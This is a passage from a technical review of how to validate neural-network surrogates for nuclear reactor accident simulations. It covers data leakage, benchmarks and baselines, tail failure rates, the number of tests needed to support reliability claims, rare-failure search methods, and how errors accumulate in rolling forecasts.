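| Power | Whole twin against instruments | 9.2% |

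The surrogate differed from the foil measurements by 17.81%, whereas the first two rows alone would lead one to expect a difference of no more than about 10%. At the foils, it must therefore have differed from the simulation by roughly 11% on average, three times its error over the whole field. Its local errors reached 70% near the control rods, the neutron source and the boundaries of the field, often where the flux was low. The team had modelled the foil holders in detail when comparing the simulation with the foils. If the surrogate's training runs left the holders out, that would explain part of the gap. Either way, the surrogate's average error over the whole field was a poor guide to its error at the foils.

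The temperature result is weak evidence, even though it looks like the best in the table. The reference was a straight line, fitted to measurements near the pool surface, that rises from 26.2 °C to 27.2 °C over five hours. An error of 1.37% is nearly 0.4 °C, more than a third of that rise. A forecast that the pool would stay at its starting temperature would have had an error of only about 1.9%.

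To test the whole twin, operators twice took the reactor from zero to 10% power, up to 65% and back to zero. The average difference was 9.2%, which just meets the team's own target of more than 90% accuracy. Theos and colleagues attribute most of this difference to possible errors in the curves that relate control-rod position to reactivity, and to errors passing from one module to the next. Developers can't measure how errors pass between modules by scoring each module separately, so they also need to test the assembled system. The team also concludes that validation before use is not enough, because a reactor's condition can come to differ from the training data.

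All of this was normal operation, so it provides good evidence about the twin's daily use but very little about accidents. Developers of a surrogate depend on simulated scenarios for those.

### Defining and sampling the operating envelope

The operating envelope is the range of plant states, events and actions for which developers have validated the surrogate. The MAAP surrogate's envelope can cover at most one reactor type, one initiating failure and the sampled combinations of equipment faults and operator actions.

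Each test forecast started from ten exact MAAP states, whereas a crew would start from sensor readings. Jeong and colleagues note that instruments might not survive to measure all of these variables once the core is badly damaged. Even at Purdue's undamaged reactor, the plant data contained noise, gaps and outliers, and one position sensor gave false readings when nearby objects reflected its signal. Developers should include such faults in the test inputs or restrict the envelope to times when the instruments are working properly.

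The other concerns the code's physical inputs. The 11,000 runs differ in equipment and timing but appear to use a single setting of MAAP's physics, so the surrogate cannot show how the forecast would change if the fuel produced more heat than analysts assumed. To cover the third bracket of the error budget, developers would have to vary the physical inputs in the training runs and give them to the network.

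After defining the envelope, developers need to sample it. A full grid is rarely possible, since ten inputs with six values each would take more than 60 million runs. Giacomini and Díez describe several schemes that need fewer runs, including Latin hypercube sampling. To draw 1,000 scenarios this way, a program divides the range of each input into 1,000 slices and picks the scenarios so that each slice of each input occurs exactly once. This covers the range of every input evenly but doesn't guarantee that any particular combination of values appears. Adaptive schemes add runs where the surrogate's estimated error is largest, while still exploring regions with few samples.

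Adaptive sampling is good for finding failures, but it deliberately collects difficult cases, so developers need a separate random sample to estimate how often the surrogate fails. That estimate still depends on how common each kind of accident is in the sample. Suppose a surrogate fails in 20% of accidents where the crew lowers the reactor pressure early and in 1% of the rest. If early depressurisation makes up 5% of the test set, the overall failure rate is about 2%. If real crews would do it in half of all accidents, the rate is 10.5%. Reporting the failure rate for each group separately allows a plant to weight them by its own accident frequencies.

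### Splitting by scenario

Developers have to keep test data separate from training data, which is easy to get wrong with time series. A 72-hour run in 15-minute steps contains 289 states. If each example uses ten consecutive states to predict the next one, the run yields 279 examples. One example might use the states from 10:00 to 12:15 to predict 12:30. The next uses 10:15 to 12:30 to predict 12:45, so it shares nine of its ten inputs with the first, and its tenth input is the state the first example has to predict.

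Suppose a developer holds back a random 10% of the examples. For a held-back example in the middle of a run, there is a 99% chance that at least one of its immediate neighbours, which are nearly identical to it, is in the training set. The network could then do well on the held-back examples by memorising individual accidents, which would not help it in a new one. The developer can prevent this by assigning each whole scenario to either the training set or the held-back set before cutting it into windows.

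Jeong and colleagues did this for their 1,100 test scenarios, but not within the other 9,900. They split the windows from those 9,900 at random, 90% for training and 10% for internal validation, and used the validation error to decide when to stop training and which version of the network to keep. The leak could not directly inflate the main results, which come from the 1,100 separate scenarios, and it seems to have done little harm. In the tuning run with the study's standard settings, the mean squared one-step error was 0.000206 on the internal validation windows and 0.000203 on the whole test scenarios.

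The similarity of those two numbers is a reason for caution. All the accidents begin with the same loss of cooling water, and two runs that differ only in whether the crew injects water at hour 56 are identical until then. With 9,900 training runs, many test accidents probably follow a training accident closely for hours. The test therefore mainly measures how well the surrogate interpolates between accidents in its training data. With a few dozen training runs instead of thousands, the same random split of windows could be badly misleading.

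A smaller leak occurred when the team scaled each variable to between 0 and 1 using its minimum and maximum over all 11,000 scenarios, including the test set. This probably changed little, but developers should take the limits from the training data alone. A real accident might fall outside those limits, and the test should include that possibility.

### Held-out regimes and a final unseen set

Developers can test extrapolation by holding out an entire regime. For example, they could remove every scenario in which depressurisation starts before hour 6, train on the rest, and test on the ones they removed. If the error stays within tolerance, the surrogate may cope with other modest departures from its training data. If it doesn't, they need dense training data in that region, and forecasts outside the training envelope need a warning. They can put the regime back for the final training, but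 the result still applies to regimes that nobody thought to simulate.

Developers also need one set of scenarios that they use only once. Each time they compare two designs on the test set and keep the better one, they fit the design a little to those scenarios. Jeong and colleagues chose the time step, the window length and the cut-off for rejecting doubtful forecasts on the same 1,100 scenarios they used for their main results. They acknowledge this and recommend freezing the complete procedure and testing it on newly generated scenarios. A surrogate's developers can always run the simulator again to get new data, whereas a hospital or a grid operator may have to wait years for it. A sound arrangement would be for somebody else to generate the final set after the developers have handed over the finished model.

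Price, Riva and colleagues (2026) argue in *CTF4Nuclear* that the usual practice of letting developers choose their own datasets and hold the test data gives them an incentive to report optimistic results. Developers could have retrained until the result looked good, so nobody can rule that out. CTF4Nuclear is a public benchmark in which developers get the training data and an independent referee scores their predictions on a withheld test set. The scores appear on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The planned data come from five systems, including a molten-salt reactor, a microreactor and an experimental cooling loop with real sensors. Twelve scores cover forecasting, noisy data, scarce data, and conditions between and beyond those in training.

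The first results cover only the simulated molten-salt reactor. The benchmark includes a trivial forecast in which the last observed state never changes. This forecast scored 62.67 out of 100 on average, and only one of the 18 learned methods did better. That method, PyKoopman, approximates the reactor's behaviour with linear equations in transformed variables and scored 70.97. Under conditions beyond those in training, however, PyKoopman scored 42.56 and the trivial forecast 90.65. The trivial forecast is hard to beat partly because this reactor's state changes slowly in the simulation. Any test of a surrogate should include such a baseline, since the surrogate's error may be small only because the system barely changed.

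A referee keeps developers from marking their own work but does not make the scenarios realistic. Price and colleagues concede that the pumping and cooling changes used to generate their molten-salt data are not strictly physical. The final scenarios for a particular plant still have to come from that plant's operating envelope.

### Equipment and actions the crew cannot foresee

Even with a perfect split, the MAAP surrogate's results would still depend on the true record of later equipment states and actions, which no crew would have. When Jeong and colleagues froze the ten on/off signals at their initial values, the median R² for the conventionally trained version of the network fell from 0.899 to −4.68. R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than a flat line at each variable's true average, so −4.68 means a squared error nearly six times that of the flat line.

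The frozen test is harsher than real use because it assumes that nothing starts, stops or fails for three days. In one of the test accidents, the crew begins to lower the pressure at hour 5, injection and containment spray stop at hour 6, a heat exchanger fails at hour 32, a feedwater pump stops at hour 49, and the crew injects water from outside at hour 56. A forecast with frozen signals would miss all these events, but a crew would at least enter its own planned actions. The accuracy a crew could expect probably lies between the two results, but the study did not measure it.

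To measure it, developers have to supply each kind of signal as the crew would know it.

| Signal | What the crew knows | How to supply it in a test |
|---|---|---|
| The crew's own actions | The plan, though outside water can enter only once the pressure is low enough | Use the planned time, delayed until the forecast pressure allows it |
| Automatic starts of injection, charging pumps and spray | The values that trigger them | Apply the trigger rule to the forecast at every step |
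| Later equipment failures | Roughly how likely they are | Repeat the forecast with a range of failure times |

The automatic starts matter most for judging the published result because they carry information about the plant's true state. Containment spray starts when the containment pressure reaches a set value. Giving the network the true start time in effect gives it the time when the real pressure reached that value, even if its own forecast pressure has drifted. Without this input, the start rule has to use the forecast pressure. If that pressure is slightly too low, the rule may never start the spray, and the surrogate will forecast a different accident from then on.

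Developers should report the network's accuracy both when it is given the true record and when it is given only what the crew would know. The first figure isolates the network's errors, and the second is the one that matters for advice. The gap between them should be smaller for a six-hour forecast than for a 72-hour one, since less can fail in six hours.

A crew choosing among 343 plans also needs the surrogate to rank them correctly, which an average error does not measure. Testing this requires groups of MAAP runs in which the same accident unfolds under different plans. Developers have to keep each group together when they split the runs into training and test sets. They can then measure how often the surrogate picks the plan that MAAP ranks best, and how much worse the outcome is when it picks another. A surrogate that predicts temperatures 40 K too low under every plan would still rank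 the plans correctly, while one with errors of only 10 K could pick the worse of two plans with similar outcomes.

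## Measuring accuracy and rare failures

Developers have to measure the error over the full rollout of each test scenario, because a low one-step error is weak evidence about a 72-hour forecast. While tuning their network, Jeong and colleagues trained 19 versions and measured both errors for each. The version with the lowest rollout error ranked 14th on one-step error. The version with the lowest one-step error was among the worst over full rollouts, with about six times the squared error of the best. The team trained each version only once, so chance explains some of this mismatch.

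Each scenario also needs its own score. The 1,100 test scenarios contain about 307,000 forecast steps. The average error across all of them could be 2% because every forecast is 2% out, or because 95% of the forecasts are perfect and the rest are 40% out. A crew dealing with a single accident would want to know how likely the forecasts for that accident are to be badly wrong.

Developers also need a baseline, such as persistence, the trivial forecast in the CTF4Nuclear benchmark that repeats the last observed state. PyKoopman beat persistence on short-term forecasts by 87.46 to 81.20, but lost on long-term ones by 31.12 to 71.79. Reservoir computing, another method, beat persistence at both ranges, but Price and colleagues ranked it lower overall because it produced no result on two tasks with scarce data and received the minimum score of −100 on each. Because whether a method beats persistence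 can depend on how far ahead it forecasts, developers need to compare their surrogate with the baseline at the forecast range the crew will use.

Persistence should be easy to beat over three days of a severe accident, though perhaps not over the next half hour. A tougher baseline would replay the training run that most resembles the accident so far, with similar equipment states and actions. With 9,900 training runs to choose from, this might do quite well. The main results of the MAAP surrogate study include neither baseline for rollouts, and Jeong and colleagues note that no earlier surrogate has published comparable figures. The results therefore show how accurate the surrogate is, but not how much of that accuracy a trivial method would have achieved.

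### MAE, RMSE and R²

Let y(t,d) be the simulator's value for variable d at step t, and ŷ(t,d) the surrogate's forecast of it. For one scenario with T forecast steps and D variables, the study uses the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

MAE = (1/T) Σ_t (1/D) Σ_d |ŷ(t,d) − y(t,d)|

RMSE = (1/T) Σ_t √[(1/D) Σ_d (ŷ(t,d) − y(t,d))²]

On the study's scale of 0 to 1, an error of 0.02 is 2% of a variable's range. If four variables are each off by 2% at some step, the MAE and the RMSE are both 2%. If one variable is off by 8% and the other three are exact, the MAE is still 2% but the RMSE is 4%, because RMSE gives more weight to a large error in a single variable. RMSE as defined here is less sensitive to a short period of large errors than the more common version, which takes one square root over the whole scenario.

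The formula for R², with ȳ(d) for the flat line at each variable's true average, is

R² = 1 − Σ (y(t,d) − ŷ(t,d))² / Σ (y(t,d) − ȳ(d))²,

where both sums run over all steps and variables. Nobody could draw the flat line in advance, since it uses the average of the whole accident, but it contains no information about when anything happens. A surrogate with an R² below 0 has a larger squared error than that line, so it has followed the accident very badly overall. Jeong and colleagues count every such scenario as a failure, so their failure fraction is the share of scenarios with R² below 0.

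R² depends on how much the variables change during the scenario, as well as on the surrogate's errors. If the surrogate's squared errors add up to 0.5 and the flat line's add up to 10, R² is 0.95. If the surrogate makes the same errors in a quieter accident, where the flat line's squared errors add up to only 0.4, R² is −0.25. The sums also pool all ten variables, so those that swing through most of their range influence the score most, whether or not they matter to the crew.

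### The median and the tail

The study's reference model is a version of the network trained on some of its own predictions. Its results on the 1,100 test scenarios appear here alongside those of the conventionally trained version.

| Score per scenario | Reference model | Conventionally trained |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Mean R² | 0.836 | 0.604 |
| Scenarios with R² below 0 | 3.2% | 9.7% |
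| Scenarios with R² of 0.99 or more | 18.9% | 23.0% |

With a median R² of 0.938, the typical error is still about a quarter of the typical distance between a variable and its average. This is because the squared error is 6.2% of the squared error from always predicting the average, and the square root of 0.062 is about 0.25.

The median also does not measure how bad the worst forecasts are. Every scenario below the median could get much worse without changing it. The two versions of the network have medians only 0.04 apart, yet one fails three times as often as the other. Bad forecasts affect the mean more, which is why it is lower than the median in both columns, but many mediocre forecasts can produce the same mean as a few terrible ones. For the reference model, one scenario in ten scored below about 0.65, 6.1% scored below 0.5, and 35 scenarios scored below 0. Developers should report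 figures like these alongside the median.

Retraining the same network changes the tail of its error distribution more than the middle. Jeong and colleagues trained it four times with different random seeds, which change the network's starting values, the order of its training data and which inputs the program replaces with predictions.

| Training run | Median R² | Failures in 1,100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
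| Reference | 0.938 | 35 |
| Second | 0.952 | 53 |
| Third | 0.948 | 30 |
| Fourth | 0.950 | 51 |

The run with the best median had the most failures. On average, 3.8% of scenarios failed, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point between runs. The 95% confidence interval for the reference model's failure fraction is 2.3% to 4.4%. The second run's 4.8% can fall outside this interval because the interval accounts only for chance in which scenarios were in the test set. An operator would use one particular trained network, so developers have to test that one. The four runs also don't amount to 4,400 independent tests, since they all used the same 1,100 accidents.

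Among the settings with time steps of 15 minutes or less, the team chose the one with the fewest failures and would have used the median only to break a tie. The chosen setting had a window of ten steps. A window of thirty had a better median, 0.962, but a higher failure fraction, 3.5%. The difference in failures was only three or four scenarios, far less than the spread between seeds, so another training run could easily have reversed the choice. The case for the rule is clearer with the conventionally trained network, where the longer window raised the median from 0.899 to 0.929 but roughly doubled the failure fraction, from 9.7% to 19.8%.

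Coarser steps did better on both measures. With hourly steps and a window of ten, only 1.4% of scenarios failed and the median was 0.963. Jeong and colleagues still used finer steps because the core can uncover and heat up quickly. The timing tolerance also favors finer steps, since an hourly forecast cannot place a temperature crossing within the 45 minutes that the earlier example allowed.

How far into the tail of the error distribution to look depends on what happens to the bad forecasts. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (Janssen, Branca and Buck, 2026) compared four kinds of surrogate for the chemistry of gas in space, tuned for speed and for the 99th percentile of the error, which only one prediction in a hundred exceeds. On one dataset, MultiONet was wrong by a factor of about 4 on average and LatentNeuralODE by about 5. At the 99th percentile,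 MultiONet was wrong by a factor of about 900,000 and LatentNeuralODE by about 2,000.

Janssen and colleagues chose not to tune on the largest error, because that would prioritise eliminating rare failures over doing well in most cases. They expect a program to detect the rare failures and hand those cases back to the slow solver. That is reasonable if the detection works and there is time to run the solver, but a crew that has to act within minutes may have neither. A requirement of at most one unsafe failure in a thousand also concerns errors well beyond the 99th percentile.

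### Errors in kelvin and minutes

A crew does not decide anything on the basis of R². Jeong and colleagues therefore added checks on the core-exit temperature, which they describe as study tolerances rather than validated operating limits. A forecast breaks the engineering criteria if

- its peak temperature differs from MAAP's by more than 100 K,
- it and MAAP both cross 1,477 K, but more than 60 minutes apart, or
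- only one of them crosses, so that the forecast has missed a crossing or invented one.

The team applied these criteria to 550 of the test scenarios, the half they had kept for evaluating a method of rejecting doubtful forecasts. Before any rejections, 21.3% of the reference model's forecasts failed at least one criterion, while only 3.3% had an R² below 0. The model therefore failed more than six times as often when judged by the criteria, which are closer to an operator's decision than R² is.

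The two kinds of failure can also occur in different scenarios. In the scenario with the worst R² (−1.795), the predicted peak temperature was off by 39.4 K, well within the tolerance. R² averages ten variables over 279 steps, whereas the peak is a single value. A forecast can therefore get the peak right and most of the accident wrong, or follow nine variables well and miss the critical threshold crossing in the tenth.

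Even these criteria are too loose for the crew in the worked example. A forecast that puts the crossing 60 minutes late passes, though the example allowed 45 minutes for all errors combined. The criteria also count predicting a crossing too late the same as predicting it too early, and missing a crossing the same as predicting one that never happens. To test the requirement set out earlier, developers would have to count late predictions and missed crossings separately from early predictions and false alarms.

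Other results suggest that the direction of the error matters here. For the variables most relevant to the guideline actions, the median R² was 0.61, compared with 0.90 over all ten variables. The average error reached 8.1% of the range for steam-generator pressure and 4.8% to 6.6% for the coolant-loop and core-exit temperatures. At most steps, the network underestimated the variables that rise as the accident gets worse, which is a non-conservative error. These figures come from the conventionally trained network. The reference model may do better, but nobody should assume so without measuring it. Jeong and colleagues say that the surrogate should not be used to establish safety margins.

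### What a clean test record proves

Suppose developers have improved the surrogate until it passes every test. The number of tests then limits what they can claim. If the surrogate fails in a fraction p of scenarios, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

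| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A surrogate that fails in at least one scenario in a thousand has at most a one-in-twenty chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. Passing them all would therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The MAAP study used 1,100 test scenarios, too few to support that claim. Even if the surrogate had passed every one, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 0.27%, or about one in 370.

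Developers can allow for some failures if they decide how many before testing starts. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 4,700 tests with one failure and about 6,300 with two. If they retrain the network after a failure, the count restarts.

A surrogate that only just meets the requirement will probably not pass. One that fails once in 2,000 scenarios, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 58,000 scenarios. Developers who expect a few failures should therefore plan a larger test that permits them. Showing that a surrogate is inadequate takes far fewer tests. At the MAAP surrogate's 21.3% failure rate on the engineering criteria, twenty scenarios would expose at least one failure more than 99% of the time.

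The formula assumes that developers draw the scenarios independently and at random from the accidents in which crews will use the surrogate. Runs of the same accident under different plans are not independent, because a surrogate that handles one plan well will probably handle most of the others well too. If developers simulate nine accidents, each under all 343 of the crew's plans, they get 3,087 runs, which would be enough for the one-in-a-thousand claim if the runs were independent. In the worst case the runs count as only nine tests, and nine tests without a failure give an upper bound of 28% on the failure rate.

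Sampling accidents at random in realistic proportions is harder still, because nobody knows how often each kind would occur. Developers can partly allow for this. If no kind of accident is more than w times as common in reality as in the test set, the real failure rate is at most w times the rate in the tests. With w at 10, showing that the real failure rate is below one in 1,000 requires showing that the test failure rate is below one in 10,000, which takes 29,956 scenarios instead of 2,995. If the test set leaves out a kind of accident, w is infinite, and running more tests from that set doesn't help.

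### How far testing can go

Decades ago, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing conventional software cannot feasibly demonstrate very low failure rates. A flight control system, for example, might need a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, or an average of one failure in ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

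Extrapolating from the faults that testers find and repair does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program's failure rates after each of its first repairs and extended it to the required rate. On that trend, the program would have needed 23 repairs, and finding the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and repairing them improves reliability less. In their example, a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also warn that a repair can introduce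 a new fault, and that tests must be statistically representative of the conditions of use. Both warnings apply to surrogates. Retraining a network to correct its forecast for one accident changes its forecasts for all the others, and there have been very few severe accidents on which to base representative tests.

These arguments are strongest for systems that run continuously and must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If each test takes time R and the system fails in a fraction p of cases, testers should expect to wait about R/p for a failure. A program that handles one input a day, but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need about 1.3 years of testing even at the one-in-a-billion level. Butler and Finelli thought few systems would qualify, partly because someone has to check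 whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

An accident surrogate comes close to qualifying. Checking an answer means running MAAP, so R is the length of a MAAP run, but the target is one failure in a thousand accidents rather than one in a billion flights. If a run took ten minutes (an invented figure), 2,995 scenarios would take three weeks on one computer or ten hours on fifty. Even 29,956 scenarios would take fifty computers only about four days. Jeong and colleagues already had 11,000 runs. Computing time is therefore a weak excuse for not demonstrating a failure rate of one in a thousand against the simulator. The harder objections are that the real mix of accidents is unknown and that MAAP itself may be wrong, and more MAAP runs would not resolve either.

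Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He considers quantification important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, which British nuclear operators must also show. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard similarly recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

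### Searching for rare failures

Random testing spends most of its runs on scenarios that the surrogate handles easily. Importance sampling concentrates on the difficult ones and corrects for doing so. If scenario x has probability p(x) in reality and developers draw it with probability q(x), they give it the weight p(x)/q(x). With F = 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimated failure rate is

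P = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose crews would lower the reactor pressure early in 5% of accidents, and developers suspect that the surrogate does badly in those accidents. They run 1,000 such scenarios and 1,000 others. Each early scenario has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each of the others has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If the surrogate fails on 40 of the early scenarios and one of the others, the estimated failure rate is (40 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.9)/2,000, or about 0.3%. A plain random sample of the same size would have contained only about 100 early scenarios, with about four failures among them.

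Importance sampling works well when developers already know roughly where the failures are, but the example also shows that it can be badly misleading when they don't. The single failure among the other scenarios supplies almost a third of the estimate. Without it, the estimate would have been 0.2% and would have looked quite precise.

Adaptive stress testing searches for rare failures. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. At each step of a simulation, a learning program chooses the disturbances, such as the other pilot's manoeuvres. Its reward increases when the aircraft come close to collision and decreases with each unlikely disturbance, so it learns to find the most probable ways for the system to fail. For an accident surrogate, the disturbances might be equipment failure times, sensor errors and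 delays in the crew's actions. The search produces examples of failures but not a failure rate, and finding none is only weak evidence that none exist.

A learned search can be combined with importance sampling. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around a self-driving car at the moments when they mattered most, then weighted the outcomes to recover an unbiased accident rate. They reported that this sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They could estimate how often each manoeuvre occurs from records of ordinary driving, but no such records exist for severe accidents.

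A search for a surrogate's errors needs a slow MAAP run for every scenario it tries, because the surrogate's forecast has to be checked against MAAP's. Tests of a collision-avoidance system need no such comparison, since the simulation itself shows whether two aircraft have collided. A quick-to-compute sign of probable error would reduce the number of MAAP runs. Janssen and colleagues tested disagreement among five copies of a network trained with different random seeds as such a sign. For their two fully connected designs, the 20% of predictions with the most disagreement included more than 80% of the worst errors, defined as the largest 1%.

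Even that might save only a modest share of the runs. If the flagged fifth of scenarios contained 80% of a surrogate's failures, developers could split their MAAP runs equally between the flagged fifth and the rest, and weight the results. They would then need 36% fewer runs than with random sampling to estimate a low failure rate equally precisely. If a flagged 1% of scenarios contained 99% of the failures, the same split would need only about a twenty-fifth as many runs as random sampling. Large savings like Feng's therefore require a sign that narrows the failures to a very small part of the operating envelope.

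## How errors grow over a rolling forecast

Each step of a rolling forecast adds a small error and enlarges or reduces the errors already in its input. Over several hundred steps, the total error depends mostly on whether the network enlarges or reduces these inherited errors.

### A bound on the accumulated error

Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris (2026), in *Small Models, Strong Priors*, derive a simple bound on this total for surrogates of fluid and wave simulations. Write g for one step of the reference simulator, f for one step of the surrogate, xₙ for the simulator's state after n steps and x̂ₙ for the forecast of it. The error is Eₙ = ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖, where the double bars stand for whatever measure of size the developers choose. The bound uses two numbers:

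- ε is the largest error the surrogate makes in one step from a true state, so ‖g(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε.
- L, the growth factor, is the most by which one step of the surrogate can multiply the difference between two inputs, so ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

The next error is the difference between the simulator's step from the true state and the surrogate's step from the forecast state. Going from one to the other by way of f(xₙ) gives

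Eₙ₊₁ = ‖g(xₙ) − f(x̂ₙ)‖ ≤ ‖g(xₙ) − f(xₙ)‖ + ‖f(xₙ) − f(x̂ₙ)‖ ≤ ε + L Eₙ.

If the forecast starts from an exact state, the error is at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. Adding up the series for n steps gives

Eₙ ≤ ε (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1), or nε when L = 1.

Here is the bound for an ε of 0.003, on a scale where 1 is a variable's full range, with steps of 15 minutes.

| Growth factor L | After 24 steps (6 hours) | After 279 steps (about 70 hours) |
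|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| 1.02 | 0.09 | 37 |

With L at 0.98, the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L) = 0.15, however long the forecast runs, because old errors fade about as fast as new ones arrive. With L at 1.02, the bound reaches 37 times the variable's full range, which is useless. Halving ε would only lower it to 19, while reducing L from 1.02 to 1 would lower it to 0.84. For a long forecast, it is therefore better to work on L first. For a six-hour forecast, the three values of L give similar bounds, and halving ε still halves the bound.

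### What the bound requires

The 0.003 in the table is close to the average one-step error of the MAAP surrogate, but ε in the derivation is the largest one-step error. A network that is off by 0.002 on 99 of every 100 steps and by 0.1 on the other has an average error of about 0.003. Its ε is 0.1, and with L at 0.98 the bound after 279 steps rises from 0.15 to 5. Averaging over variables hides large errors in the same way. Testing reveals only the largest error found so far, so guaranteeing a value of ε or L requires a mathematical proof about the network.

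ε also includes errors that no amount of training can remove. MAAP keeps track of far more than the ten variables the surrogate forecasts. Two accidents with identical readings over the last ten steps may continue differently because the core is more damaged in one of them, and the surrogate can match at most one of the two.

When a surrogate reads a window of past states, developers have to measure the error over the whole window. At each step, the program drops the oldest state, moves the others back one place and adds the new prediction. Moving a state does not shrink its error, so if developers measure the window's error by its largest entry, L cannot be below 1, even for a very stable network.

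Giving older entries less weight solves this. For example, suppose a network uses a window of two states and passes on at most 0.7 of an error in the latest state plus 0.2 of an error in the one before. We define the size of the window's error as the larger of the latest error and 0.92 times the older one. At the next step, the latest state becomes the older one, so its weighted error shrinks to 0.92 of what it was. The error passed on to the new prediction is at most 0.7 + 0.2/0.92 = 0.917 times the old size. L is the larger of these two factors, 0.92, so the accumulated error cannot exceed 12.5ε. Without the weights, the bound would be 279ε after 279 steps.

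This method can still greatly overestimate how fast errors grow. It would give a growth factor of about 2.4 for a network that continues a trend by doubling the latest value and subtracting the one before, although a single error in that network's input grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

On/off signals cause a different problem when a rule sets them from the forecast, as it would have to in real use. Two forecasts could differ slightly in containment pressure, with the spray starting in only one of them. The difference after the next step may be thousands of times larger, so no useful L covers that step. Developers have to test such moments separately, for example by forecasting the accident both with and without the spray starting.

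### The limit in chaotic systems

A system is chaotic if its own dynamics make tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially on average, until the two trajectories no longer resemble each other. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate of this growth, so a small difference δ becomes about δe^(λt) after time t. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time a small difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

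A surrogate that reproduces such a system has to separate nearby states as fast as the system does. Its growth factor L for a step of length Δt therefore cannot be below e^(λΔt), and Sankaran and colleagues point out that no training method can avoid this limit. A network with a smaller L would damp differences that grow in the real system.

If the crew can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast stays useful for about

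t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose the Lyapunov time is 6 hours (an invented figure) and the tolerable error is 10% of a variable's range.

| Error in the starting state | Useful length of the forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14 hours |
| 0.1% | 28 hours |
| 0.01% | 41 hours |

Each tenfold improvement in instrument accuracy adds 14 hours to the useful forecast. A useful 72-hour forecast would need starting values with errors smaller than one part in a million. The reference simulator has the same limit, so a better surrogate would not help.

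The growth rate can also depend strongly on where the system starts. In *Rollout Scheduling for Chaotic Neural ODEs*, Nayanananda and Xie (2026) measured the rate over half a Lyapunov time from 4,000 starting states in each of several standard test systems. Its standard deviation was 75% of its mean in Lorenz-63, a three-variable model of convection, but 11% in Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 40 variables. For a system like Lorenz-63, a single average for how far ahead a forecast can be trusted would be too long for some starting states and too short for others.

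Nobody seems to have reported a Lyapunov exponent for the accidents in the MAAP study. Developers could estimate it roughly by running MAAP twice from states that differ by, say, 0.1% in one pressure, and repeating this for a range of accidents. If the runs stay close, chaos does not limit the forecast, and any rapid growth in the surrogate's error comes from the surrogate.

### Instability that comes from the model

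The same pair of runs with the surrogate would show how much error growth the network adds. The distinction matters because developers can remove instability in the network through training, but they can respond to chaos only with shorter forecasts, better measurements or a forecast of the range of possible outcomes.

Long rollouts can also help distinguish chaos from model instability. A faithful model of a chaotic system eventually departs from the true trajectory, but it stays on one the system could have followed. An unstable network may produce values the system could never reach. Nayanananda and Xie saw this with the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes phenomena such as unstable flame fronts. Most of their trained models gave useful short forecasts, but all of them eventually failed in rollouts of 200 Lyapunov times, meaning that the numbers overflowed or exceeded five times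 the largest value in the reference data. The equation's true solutions stay bounded, so chaos cannot explain these failures.

In *Surrogate modeling of drift-reduced Braginskii turbulence with resistivity-conditioned Koopman neural operators*, Shaa, Lim and colleagues (2026) traced an instability to its source. They trained separate networks for the density, electron temperature, electric potential and vorticity (a measure of local rotation) of the turbulent plasma at the edge of a fusion device. At a plasma resistivity left out of training, the one-step R² was at least 0.998 for the first three and 0.76 for vorticity. All four networks beat persistence over one step.

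Each network applies a linear update to an internal representation of the plasma. By the team's two measures, one update in the vorticity network could multiply a fluctuation's power by 91 or by 462, compared with at most 4 in the other networks. One-step tests did not expose this because a later part of the network limits the size of the output. When the team ran the networks on their own predictions for 12 steps, the vorticity error grew fastest. The other three errors grew slowly, but 12 steps are too few to show that those networks are stable, since a power gain of 4 still doubles a fluctuation's amplitude.

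Shaa and colleagues link the instability to how they divided the problem among separate networks. In the plasma equations, vorticity depends on how the electric potential varies in space, but nothing made the networks' predictions satisfy that relation. A plant surrogate could have a similar weakness if it forecast pressures and water levels without a constraint to keep them physically consistent.

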